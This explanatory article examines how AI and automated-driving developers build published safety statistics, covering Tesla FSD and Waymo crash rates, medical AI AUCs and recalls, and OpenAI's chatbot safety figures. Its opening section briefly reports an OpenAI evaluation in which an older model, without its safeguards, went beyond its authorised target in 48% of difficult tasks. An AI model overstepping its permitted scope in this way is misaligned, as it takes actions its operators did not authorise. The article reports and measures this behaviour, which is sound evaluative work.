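# Statistical pitfalls in AI developers' published safety comparisons

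## How a published safety comparison is put together

A safety comparison is a published statistic that compares how often a product fails with how often something else fails at the same job. Companies that build driving systems, medical AI and general-purpose AI models such as chatbots publish these comparisons, usually to show that a product does less harm than people, a rival product or an earlier version. Customers see the figures on web pages and in launch announcements, and regulators see them in applications for approval.

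Most of these comparisons have the same few parts. They need a definition of failure, which statisticians call an event, such as a crash, a missed diagnosis or a harmful answer. They also need a count of the events and a measure of exposure, which is the amount of opportunity for an event to occur, in miles, patients or conversations. The same two numbers are needed for a baseline, which is whatever the developer compares the product with. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, describes the exercise as "4 simple counts": crashes and miles for the automated system, and crashes and miles for the benchmark. The headline figure is calculated from these four counts with a few divisions.

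### Four headline claims

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a system that steers and brakes but requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In November 2025 the company opened a safety page with a live mileage counter and a claim of "7x fewer major collisions", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). A major collision is roughly one violent enough to set off an airbag. Tesla's product page, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, gives the same figure. It is the ratio of two averages that appear in TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*: 5.1 million miles per major collision with FSD on, and about 699,000 for all American drivers.

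Waymo's driverless cars have no human driver and work only within set places and conditions, called their operating domain. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes.

Vendors of medical AI more often quote an AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the disease than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, with random guessing as the baseline. It includes no count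 of harm and no exposure, so it does not directly measure how many patients come to less harm.

The AI laboratories' claims look more like the carmakers'. In October 2025 OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an update to ChatGPT's default model had cut responses falling short of the company's desired behaviour by 65% to 80%. The figures cover conversations about severe mental illness, self-harm and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The event is a response that does not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines, and the baseline is the 15 August version of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the new model did so 0% of the time.

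### From counts to a headline

Three formulas cover most of the arithmetic:

Rate = events ÷ exposure

Rate ratio = the product's rate ÷ the baseline's rate

Percentage reduction = (1 − rate ratio) × 100

Waymo's cars, for example, had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77. The ratio of these rates is 0.18, which is a reduction of 82%. The figure of "841 fewer" injury crashes comes from the same two rates. Over 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about 1,023 injury crashes at the benchmark rate, while Waymo's cars had about 182. The 841 is the difference between that estimate and Waymo's count, so it depends on the benchmark as much as on the cars.

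Tesla North reports 715 major collisions in a little over 3.6 billion miles, or 0.20 per million miles. The baseline is one collision per 699,000 miles, or 1.43 per million. The ratio of the two rates is 0.14, which means 86% fewer collisions, and its inverse is about 7, which is where Tesla's "7x" comes from. Tesla's 86% reduction is therefore similar to Waymo's 82%. This doesn't show that the two systems are equally safe, because the companies count different events against different baselines, and a Tesla has a human in the driver's seat whose job is to prevent crashes.

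Developers may report a percentage rise in successes when readers are thinking about failures, but readers can't convert that into a percentage fall in failures without knowing the starting rate. In one set of mental-health tests from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the share of acceptable responses more than tripled, from 27.3% to 92.6%, while the share of unacceptable ones fell by 90%, from 72.7% to 7.4%. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. That could mean a rise from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters of the failures, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which would remove only one in eight.

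### Miles between crashes

Developers can write a crash rate either way up. "Crashes per million miles" and "miles between crashes" hold the same information, since each is one divided by the other, but they leave different impressions. Waymo borrows an example from the RAVE checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of automated vehicles' crash records. Two imaginary driving systems each go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their baselines do:

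| | Miles per crash, system and baseline | Crashes in 2 million miles, system and baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000,000 and 750,000 | 2 and 2.7 | 25% |
| System B | 500,000 and 250,000 | 4 and 8 | 50% |

The two improvements look identical in miles between crashes, but B's reduction in crashes is proportionally twice as large as A's, and it prevents four crashes while A's prevents fewer than one. Crashes per mile is the better measure because it is proportional to the number of people in crashes. When crashes are rare, even a small drop in their number adds a great many miles between crashes.

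The same stretching affects any claim in the form "so many times fewer". Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, against roughly one per 660,000 for American drivers overall, a multiple of eight. By November, Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, was quoting the company's claim as nine. For every 100 major collisions at the baseline rate, raising the multiple from seven to nine reduces the number from about 14 to about 11, which is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Raising it from one to two removes 50.

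Safety claims are harder to compare when some are given as multiples and others as percentage reductions. A letter published by Senator Markey's office cites a reported statement by Tesla's chief financial officer that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one with a human driver, and a chart of Elon Musk's claiming "85% less crashes". If both figures are read as crash rates, "10x safer" is a 90% reduction, and "85% less crashes" is just under 7x safer.

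### Why these comparisons are not experiments

The carmakers' headline figures come from observational comparisons, in which the analyst takes two groups as they are and tries to allow for the differences between them. Tesla's owners choose when to switch FSD on, and Waymo's cars go where customers ask to go. A randomised trial of FSD would leave the choice to chance, for example by tossing a coin before each journey to decide whether to use the system. Rain, darkness, roadworks and careless drivers would then be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in crashes too large to be luck would be due to FSD.

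The differences that matter most are confounders, which are conditions that affect the risk and are distributed differently in the two groups. Crashes are generally more frequent late at night, so if owners used FSD mostly by day and drove themselves after midnight, FSD would look safer than it is. Snow also makes driving dangerous, but Waymo points out that its cities get no appreciable snowfall, and its human benchmark comes from the same places, so snow does not confound that comparison. However, the result can't be used to predict how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter.

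An analyst can adjust only for confounders that have been measured, whereas random assignment would also balance the unmeasured ones, on average. Waymo weights its human benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it cannot do the same for time of day because the public mileage data are annual averages. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier in support of European approval, splits the results by class of road and lists four factors that the fleet-wide studies do not control for: traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, and the complexity of the driving. Tesla says readers should treat the results as observational associations, "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment".

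AI laboratories can give the old and new models identical test conversations, so that only the model differs. OpenAI does this, but it picks conversations likely to go wrong and warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with the deployed model. Its estimate of a 65% to 80% reduction is for production traffic, but it compares an earlier period with a later one, and the users and their conversations may have changed along with the model.

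### Who holds the data

Outsiders can often find out about events such as crashes, but exposure, such as miles driven, is harder to find out. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, makes companies report certain crashes that involve automated driving and driver-assistance systems, but those reports do not give crashes per mile driven. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a tension between access and independence. The company that built the system is usually the one with the logs, the mileage and the circumstances of each failure, and it has an interest in how the comparison comes out because it has cars, software or subscriptions to sell, or a regulator to persuade.

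Developers' own studies are still useful, and Lin and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Without Waymo's mileage, nobody could have calculated a driverless crash rate. But companies differ in how much of their analysis they let others redo. Waymo publishes its miles by location and the identification numbers of the federal crash reports it counted. Tesla's federal reports are released with relevant details blacked out, and Koopman writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that no other company redacts to this degree. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, encountered the same redactions when they reported on deaths in cars with Tesla's systems engaged. Outsiders have even less data on chatbots, since both the failures and the total number of conversations are stored on the company's servers.

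### Right sums, wrong claim

A developer can do the arithmetic correctly and still get a figure that does not support its claim. Waymo gives an example in which the mistake would make the developer look worse. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the second figure is the fair baseline. An analyst who used the first, which often appears in official summaries, would wrongly conclude that an average fleet crashed nearly twice as often as human drivers.

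Tesla tells drivers that with FSD engaged and supervised "your likelihood of being in a collision goes down", as quoted by Tesla North. This is a causal claim, addressed to a driver deciding whether to switch the system on. But Tesla's figure of seven compares FSD miles with the miles of every motorist in the country, in cars of every age. Even if the figure is exactly right, it doesn't establish whether switching FSD on would make that driver less likely to be in a collision.

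Tesla concedes that the assumptions behind its national average may skew the figure in either direction, but calls the improvement in safety "clear and undeniable". Koopman argues that the same safety data supports no useful conclusion, and that a like-for-like test might show FSD to be safer or more dangerous. Most of the biases Koopman lists favour Tesla, but few are quantified, and the disagreement depends on their size. A seven-to-one gap could survive a fair amount of bias, but determining whether it survives this much would require data that Tesla has and its critics lack.

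Faults can enter at every part of a comparison. In a driving comparison, the two sides may count different things as a crash, or one side may miss some crashes. One side may also drive easier miles, and a difference in the mix of roads can widen an overall gap or reverse it. Deaths are so rare that even a very large mileage may include too few to compare. A medical model may be used in a new hospital whose patients are unlike those in the vendor's test. Baselines go out of date, and companies revise them. An AI service's misuse rate is the share of its users, accounts or conversations found to break its rules against harmful use, so it depends partly on how hard the company looks. Harmful answers can seem to become less common because somebody changed the test or the definition. Checking for any of these problems requires data that developers mostly keep private.

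## Counting the events

Before a crash appears in a carmaker's safety statistics, the company has to define what counts as a crash, find out that one has happened, and decide whether its automated system was driving. Some statistics also depend on what the company reports to a regulator. Analysts usually learn about the crashes in the baseline from police officers and government surveys instead.

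Every way of counting crashes misses some. This does little harm if both sides of the comparison miss the same share. If the product has 10 crashes and the comparison group has 40 over equal mileage, the rate ratio is 0.25, and it is still 0.25 if half of the crashes on each side are missed. But if half of the product's crashes are missed and none of the comparison group's are, the ratio falls to 0.125 and the product looks twice as safe as it is.

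### Airbags and tow trucks

Tesla takes its definition from a federal regulation. A collision counts if it fires a restraint that cannot be reset, such as an airbag, or if it changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla calls the collision major if a restraint fired and minor if none did.

Tesla takes its national baseline from the Crash Investigation Sampling System (CISS), a NHTSA survey of police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Many of these crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, since a car can need a tow because of a bent wheel. The baseline therefore includes crashes that Tesla would exclude from its own count of major collisions.

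Tesla's executives had been saying that FSD was ten times safer than human drivers, based on the distance between crashes in cars using either FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways. In May 2026 Reuters published a recalculation by Marco Benedetti, a research scientist at the University of Michigan and former NHTSA statistician. When Benedetti counted only airbag crashes for both Tesla's systems and human drivers, the tenfold gap shrank to about threefold, which lowers the claimed reduction in crashes per mile from 90% to about 67%. Two other traffic-safety researchers checked the calculation and agreed with it.

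Benedetti does not think that threefold is the true figure either, because the recalculation corrects only the definition of a crash. Reuters lists several other flaws that make Tesla look safer. The tenfold claim included Autopilot's highway miles, compared Tesla's cars with a much older national fleet, and left out crashes that happened more than five seconds after the system was switched off. But police records also miss some crashes by human drivers, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

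In November 2025, Tesla dropped Autopilot from the calculation and began to claim a sevenfold advantage for FSD alone, still compared with tow-away crashes. If Benedetti's correction applied unchanged, that advantage would shrink to roughly twofold. This is only a rough guide, because Benedetti's published figure concerns the older claim.

Tesla considered three federal sources before choosing the tow-away data, CISS. One of the others covers police-reported crashes of all severities, but about 72% of those in 2023 involved only property damage. The other covers only fatal crashes. Tesla says it chose CISS because its crashes "most closely align" in severity with major collisions and aren't selected by injury. That is a reasonable choice among the three. But as Reuters points out, CISS also identifies the crashes in which airbags deployed, so Tesla could have counted only those. Tesla's explanation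 does not address this, and the company did not answer Reuters's detailed questions. The letter from Senator Markey's office suggests that Tesla may have chosen the misleading figure on purpose, though its only evidence is that a better one was available.

Tesla also advertises seven times fewer minor collisions, a figure that depends on the same tow-away baseline. Tesla estimated the national rate of minor collisions by multiplying the national rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. If the baseline for major collisions is three times too high, the baseline for minor collisions is also three times too high.

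Tesla's definition can miss fatal crashes too. The company notes that the federal record of fatal crashes includes some in which no restraint deployed and some hard-to-detect crashes involving "certain object types". It doesn't name the objects, but a pedestrian or cyclist can die in a collision that barely slows a car.

### Waymo's outcomes

Waymo starts from outcomes that it can find in both its own crash reports and police records. Its figures through June 2026 are:

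| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

An injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo car, in another vehicle or on foot. For serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report and counts the crash if the officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death. The benchmark uses the same definition. If no report has arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown, so its recent counts could still rise.

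The two airbag rows show how much a definition can matter even when both sides use the same one. In about five out of six of Waymo's airbag crashes, airbags deployed only in another vehicle. The same was true of about one in three airbag crashes involving human-driven cars. Waymo's reduction is therefore 95% if only the car's own airbags count, and 82% if airbags in any vehicle count. Tesla's cars record only their own restraints, so its major collisions are most comparable to the 95% row. Comparing Tesla's 86% with Waymo's 82% therefore favours Tesla.

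All four rows count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo explains why with an example in which two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that also crashes once in 100 miles is as safe as these drivers, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the 0.5 figure. The 2022 national rates of 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles differ because the average crash involved about 1.8 vehicles.

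Counting injured people instead would make injuries per mile fall as a fleet grows, even if each car crashed as often as before. In a larger fleet, a larger share of crashes involve two of the fleet's own cars. Both cars add miles to the exposure, but the people hurt in the crash count only once.

### Crashes that the police never hear about

A benchmark built from police records makes human drivers look safer than they are, because drivers often settle minor crashes between themselves. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries are not reported to police. (The Waymo page that quotes these estimates also gives the first figure as 69.7%, citing the same study.)

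Waymo corrects its injury benchmark for unreported crashes. If 32% of injury crashes go unreported, dividing the police count by 0.68 gives an estimate of the total, which is 47% higher than the count. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, and the number of injury crashes avoided would be about 514 instead of 841.

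The 32% is uncertain. It combines police, insurance and telephone-survey data from the whole country, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily calculate a margin of error and that under-reporting may differ between cities. However, the case for a large reduction does not depend on this adjustment. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes, because no estimate exists, and its reduction in crashes with an airbag deployed in any vehicle is also 82%.

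Driverless cars have the opposite problem. Their sensors register contacts that a human driver might never mention, and federal rules require operators to report many of them. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. Waymo says that nobody can yet estimate with much certainty how often human drivers have such bumps. Comparing all of Waymo's reported crashes per mile with human drivers' police-reported crashes per mile would make the cars look much more dangerous than they are.

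Waymo's page still describes a duty to report any contact that causes damage, but the rule changed in June 2025. The law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that operators no longer have to report a crash if another vehicle hits a driverless car, the damage is less than $1,000 and there is no serious consequence such as a tow or a hospital visit. The number of reported driverless crashes could have fallen after that date even if the driving did not change.

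Waymo also excludes crashes it has reported if nothing touched its car or if the car was in a valid parking space, because police records don't include human-driven vehicles in the same situations. Both exclusions make sense and lower Waymo's count. Outsiders can check them against Waymo's published list of included crashes.

### Crashes lost with the data link

Tesla learns about crashes mainly from data its cars transmit. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarises an investigation of Autopilot, a car can send this data only if it has a mobile signal and the crash has not damaged its antenna. The agency concluded that Tesla does not know about every crash with Autopilot engaged, "even for severe crashes", and its investigators found some that the cars had never transmitted. Tesla also receives data mostly from crashes in which an airbag or other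 restraint deploys, and airbags deployed in only 18% of police-reported crashes in 2021.

The most violent crashes are the most likely to destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data because the car was catastrophically damaged. Tesla's mileage total still includes the miles these cars reported earlier, but its crash count omits the fatal crashes. The national baseline doesn't have this gap, because police attend fatal crashes whether or not the car could send data.

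The number of crashes Tesla loses this way is not public. Airbag crashes far outnumber fatal ones, so a few missing fatal crashes would hardly change the sevenfold figure for major collisions, but they would greatly affect any claim about deaths. Koopman also mentions the Benavides lawsuit, in which Tesla said it did not have the record of a severe crash, although the car had sent it.

Sometimes a count is zero because the equipment needed to record the events was never installed. Tesla's European dossier contains a table of daily collision counts in which its oldest cars, those without active safety features such as automatic braking, have zero minor collisions on every class of road for ten months. Tesla explains that these cars do not log minor collisions and leaves them out of comparisons that need such data. A reader who saw only the table might conclude that the cars had no minor collisions.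 An AI laboratory's count of accounts misusing its model similarly depends on what its detectors can identify.

### Deciding who was driving

With a supervised driving system, control can pass between the driver and the software seconds before impact, a problem that driverless systems mostly avoid. A driver who sees a truck ahead may grab the wheel, which switches the system off, and then hit the truck anyway. If the company counted only crashes in which the system was on at impact, it would attribute that crash to human driving.

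Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. Tesla says this window allows for the time a driver needs to recognise a hazard and take over, and includes cases in which the system disengages by itself. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the federal rule that requires companies to report these crashes, uses a 30-second window. Koopman argues that surprised drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond and that a longer window would probably reveal more crashes to which FSD contributed.

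The Autopilot investigation suggests that a five-second window catches most handover crashes but misses a meaningful minority. NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which drivers seemed to have switched off the automatic steering by accident, usually without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. In the other 12 (22%), it took longer, although the confusion over who was steering was the same. These cases involved an older system and a single type of mistake, so the percentage may not apply to FSD.

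A longer window isn't necessarily more accurate. With a 30-second window, a crash counts as an FSD crash even if the driver turned FSD off, drove normally for 25 seconds and then ran a red light. The federal rule is broad because it is meant to find possible defects, which investigators then examine one by one. In NHTSA's review of 956 crashes allegedly involving Autopilot, investigators set aside 81 because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, and they could not classify another 131.

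The choice matters because FSD has few crashes compared with manual driving. For highways in the first ten months of 2025, Tesla's dossier lists 142 major collisions with FSD and 2,430 in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and it reports that FSD's rate was 45% lower. If 20 of the manual crashes should have been counted under FSD, the reduction would shrink to about 36%, though those 20 are less than 1% of the manual crashes. About 100 misclassified crashes would erase the difference. The window alone is unlikely to have misclassified that many, but it could easily have changed the headline percentage. Tesla could settle the question by publishing its results for several windows.

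Companies can also count only the crashes that were their product's fault. Tesla and Waymo count crashes regardless of blame, but General Motors claims zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise, its supervised highway system. As Koopman notes, at-fault crashes are only a subset of all crashes. General Motors' figure can't be compared with the usual human crash rates, which include drivers who did nothing wrong.

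### What reaches the regulator

The federal order on crash reporting treats driverless and supervised systems differently. An operator of driverless cars has to report a crash if a vehicle needed a tow. Since June 2025, the maker of a supervised system has had to report a crash only if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. A Tesla crash that ends in a tow but meets none of these conditions need not appear in the federal data. Outsiders therefore can't use these reports to make the other obvious repair to Tesla's comparison, which would be to count tow-away crashes on both sides.

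The reports also depend on what each company knows. Driverless cars usually record a crash in detail, whereas some makers of supervised systems hear about one only if the owner complains and mentions that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than one without it for this reason alone. A ranking of carmakers by federal crash reports would therefore partly reflect their telemetry, and better telemetry would lower a company's rank. Tesla's own statistics look better when gaps in its telemetry leave out a fatal crash, but its telemetry is still relatively good, which makes it look worse in a comparison of federal reports.

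A company may also revise its count later. In January 2023 Tesla changed the crash rates in all its past safety reports, saying that it had found crashes without an airbag deployment, crashes counted twice, and invalid or duplicated mileage. The transport researcher Noah Goodall recovered the old figures from an internet archive and reported in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) that the changes to Autopilot's quarterly rates ranged from a 10.8% fall to a 12.7% rise. Removing wrongly counted crashes can only lower a rate, so the rises must have come from something else, perhaps the removal of duplicated miles.

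The figures for driving without Autopilot are harder to explain. Tesla had previously split them into driving with and without active safety features, and the revision merged the two groups. The merged rate should lie between the two old rates, but for the third quarter of 2019 the old rates were 37.0 and 54.9 crashes per 100 million miles, and the merged rate was 64.1. Goodall considers several explanations, including unusual ways of classifying safety features and data that Tesla left out, but cannot confirm any of them from what Tesla has published. The higher rate made manual driving look more dangerous in that quarter, and so made Autopilot look better by comparison.

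### Recalls and adverse events in medical AI

Failures of medical AI are easier to overlook than car crashes, because often nothing visible happens and somebody has to discover that the output was wrong. If software misses a tumour on a scan and the patient returns a year later with cancer, the hospital may never check the software's output, or may attribute the miss to the radiologist who signed the report. A doctor who notices a false alarm will probably ignore it. Someone who does connect a mistake with the device still has to report it.

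In the United States these reports go to MAUDE, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Manufacturers must report certain events, while doctors and other health workers may choose to. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched MAUDE and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They found nothing in either source for 826 of them. Yet more than half of the devices with a problem serious enough for a recall (22 of 43) were among those 826.

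Some of those reports may exist under a different name, since the search was by manufacturer and device. Also, a product sold only in America would not generate European notices. Even so, a vendor's statement that its product has no reported adverse events is weak evidence of safety when the same is true of nine out of ten AI devices.

Recalls are more definite events, but they also undercount failures. Companies decide when to issue them, and a software maker can often fix a fault with an ordinary update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error. They acknowledge that they left out updates not labelled as recalls.

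The same study also counts 182 recall events, because it treats each pairing of a recall number with a device as a separate event and some devices had several. Of these, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared by the same route. The 43% is a share of recall events. The study estimates that 96.6% of devices got through their first year without a recall. The comparison with other devices may also exaggerate the difference, since many AI devices are new and a device cleared in 2023 could not yet have been recalled in its fifth year.

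Lee and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the odds that a device is ever recalled. The odds were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for the others, and 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones. The researchers suggest that investors may push public companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units and have more staff looking for faults, so some of their extra recalls may reflect better detection. The recall data are consistent with both explanations.

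Ren and colleagues instead modelled the time from authorisation to recall, which allows for the shorter history of newer devices. Among recalled devices, the median time to recall was 458 days. Of the devices with a published clinical performance study, 2.6% had been recalled, compared with 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those for which the information was missing. After adjustment for other characteristics, devices with missing information had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the 95% range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. Ren and colleagues treat this as evidence of higher risk because they required only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. The evidence was stronger for products that combine software with hardware, which had 4.45 times the recall rate of software alone, with a range of 1.92 to 10.66.

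The two studies drew on nearly the same list of devices and ended their searches about three months apart, yet one found 60 recalled devices and the other 43. Ren and colleagues cite the earlier paper but do not reconcile the counts. Neither study measures how many patients each device was used on, so a program that has read a million scans and one that has read a hundred each count as one device.

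## Which miles are compared: exposure and the selection of easy conditions

The recall studies of medical AI had no measure of how much hospitals used each device. Carmakers can measure exposure in miles, but some miles are far more dangerous than others, and a crash rate per mile weights them equally. Two such rates are comparable only if the miles driven were about equally risky.

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) compares fatal crash rates in the 50 most populous urban areas of the United States. On surface streets (all roads except freeways), human drivers in Memphis were in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as those in Boston. The national average is about three times Boston's rate and a third of Memphis's. A driving system exactly as safe as local drivers would therefore look about three times safer than human drivers if it operated in Boston, and three times more dangerous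 if it operated in Memphis, when compared with the national average.

### Crashes have details, miles do not

An analyst can correct for such a difference by comparing crash rates within each condition, which requires both the crashes and the miles for that condition. The crash data are easier to get, because police reports usually give the place, hour and weather, and often whether a driver was drunk. Miles driven without a crash generate no such reports, so mileage data are much less detailed. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, give this as the reason analysts can't match driving conditions precisely.

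| Condition | Data on human driving | Waymo's benchmark | Tesla's comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Crashes and miles for freeways and other roads | Surface streets only | Four classes of road for its own cars, an estimate for the nation |
| District | Crash locations, and yearly traffic on larger roads | Weighted by where Waymo drives | No adjustment |
| Time of day | Commercial traffic data, few public figures | No adjustment, except in a separate study | No adjustment |
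| Weather | Crashes but not miles | Same cities, no further adjustment | No adjustment |
| Traffic | Yearly averages for each stretch of road | Partly, through location | No adjustment |
| Driver | Crashes but not miles | All local drivers | Other Tesla drivers, or all American drivers |

With public data, analysts can routinely adjust only for road type and district. For the other conditions, they have to buy data, find a local survey or accept the mismatch.

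### Drivers choose the easy miles

A driver can switch FSD on for a quiet stretch of highway and off before a confusing junction. FSD can also turn itself off, and Koopman cites reports that it does so in sun glare, which makes driving harder for people too. In both cases, the difficult miles and any crashes on them count as manual. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if it happens within five seconds of a handover, but that rule doesn't cover a driver who switches FSD off a minute before the difficult stretch.

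Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of miles are 30 times as dangerous as the rest, and that FSD is exactly as safe as a person on every kind of mile. If drivers always take over for the dangerous 2%, FSD has the crash rate of the easy miles, which we can call 1. A person who drives every mile has a rate of 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 30 = 1.58. FSD would appear to have 37% fewer crashes per mile, even though it is no safer than a person.

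Selection can also make FSD look less safe than it is. Koopman mentions anecdotal evidence that drunk people use FSD to get home, which would put some of the worst drivers in the FSD group.

Tesla calls the results in its European dossier associations because its fleet-wide studies don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving complexity, which could influence when owners use FSD. The company says it can't currently break down its fleet's data by these conditions. That is a little surprising for time of day, which is one of the simplest things a connected car could record.

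The dossier separates the results by class of road. Tesla argues that this is a meaningful proxy for difficulty, because classes of road differ in their speeds, traffic and junctions. The separation is necessary because FSD and manual driving are used on different mixes of roads. In the first ten months of 2025, highways made up 63% of FSD's miles in North America but only 46% of the miles in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Minor local roads made up 4% of the FSD miles and 11% of the manual miles. But drivers can still choose to use FSD on the easier miles within each class, and Tesla acknowledges that it can't rule this out.

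Some of the dossier's other evidence has the same weakness. Tesla reports 67% fewer signs of driver fatigue with FSD and takes this to mean that its driver monitoring works. The difference could also arise if owners used FSD less often late at night. The dossier also compares FSD in North America with manually driven Teslas in Europe, where the roads and traffic are different too.

One of Tesla's studies does record weather and time of day. Tesla ran FSD through more than 230,000 tests of scenarios such as crosswalks and roundabouts, on fixed routes in six European cities. The result is a pass rate of over 99%, which can't be compared with a human crash rate. Tesla describes these routes as structured validation, not fleet-scale data.

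### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla responds to criticism of its national average by saying that the comparison with its own manually driven cars is better. It calls this comparison the "most direct and statistically valid" setup because both sets of data come from the same fleet and data system.

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas is better than comparing it with American drivers in general, because it uses the same definition of a crash for both sides and excludes old cars of other makes. It also shows a much smaller advantage for FSD. In the highway figures that Koopman quotes, Tesla reports 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and an estimated 1.5 million for American drivers. FSD's figure is 5.9 times the national estimate and 1.8 times the figure for manually driven Teslas.

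The two groups in "the same fleet" contain somewhat different cars, though. The dossier's FSD group contains only cars with Tesla's Hardware 4 computer. The manual group drove 25 billion miles in ten months, the same pace as the 30 billion a year Tesla gives for its whole manually driven American fleet, so it must include many cars with older computers. The drivers may differ too. Koopman estimates that FSD has driven about 2,200 miles per equipped American car, so its miles come from only some owners and some trips. Owners who pay for FSD may be older or more careful, or may live in places with better roads.

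FSD's rate of major collisions was 45% lower than that of manually driven Teslas on highways, 69% lower on arterial roads, 50% lower on busier town streets and 40% lower on minor local roads. For selection alone to produce the arterial figure, manual miles on arterial roads would have to be more than three times as dangerous as FSD miles there.

No single condition seems likely to account for the reported reductions. According to Waymo, people drive only 1.5% of their miles between midnight and 4 a.m. Even if those miles were five times as dangerous as the average, a system that nobody used during those hours would look only about 6% safer. But several small effects can add up, and drivers taking over in hard moments could have a larger effect than any of them. Selection could plausibly account for much of the 40% to 50% reductions, but the arterial result is harder to explain this way.

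An earlier example is Autopilot, which drivers used mainly on highways. Noah Goodall, the transport researcher who examined Tesla's revised crash rates, also adjusted some of the company's early Autopilot figures for road type and drivers' ages. Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes than manual driving in the unadjusted figures, but only 10% fewer after the adjustment for road type. He estimated that adjusting for age would raise the reported crash rates by 11%. Both adjustments are rough because he had to estimate the roads and ages from outside sources. Tesla's current breakdown by road class accounts for road type, the larger of the two corrections, but not for drivers' ages.

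### A national highway average made from Teslas

Tesla also publishes a "U.S. average" for highways and another for all other roads. The federal sources it uses don't divide roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla calculated the ratio of its manually driven cars' crash rate on each kind of road to their overall crash rate, then multiplied the national rate by that ratio.

Tesla estimates the overall national rate at 1.43 major collisions per million miles. The two estimates that Koopman quotes are one per 1.5 million miles on highways and one per 505,000 miles on other roads, or 0.67 and 1.98 per million. These are 47% and 138% of the overall rate, and both percentages come from Teslas, so manually driven Teslas necessarily beat the national estimate by the same factor on highways as on other roads. The highway figure contains no separate information about how other Americans drive on highways.

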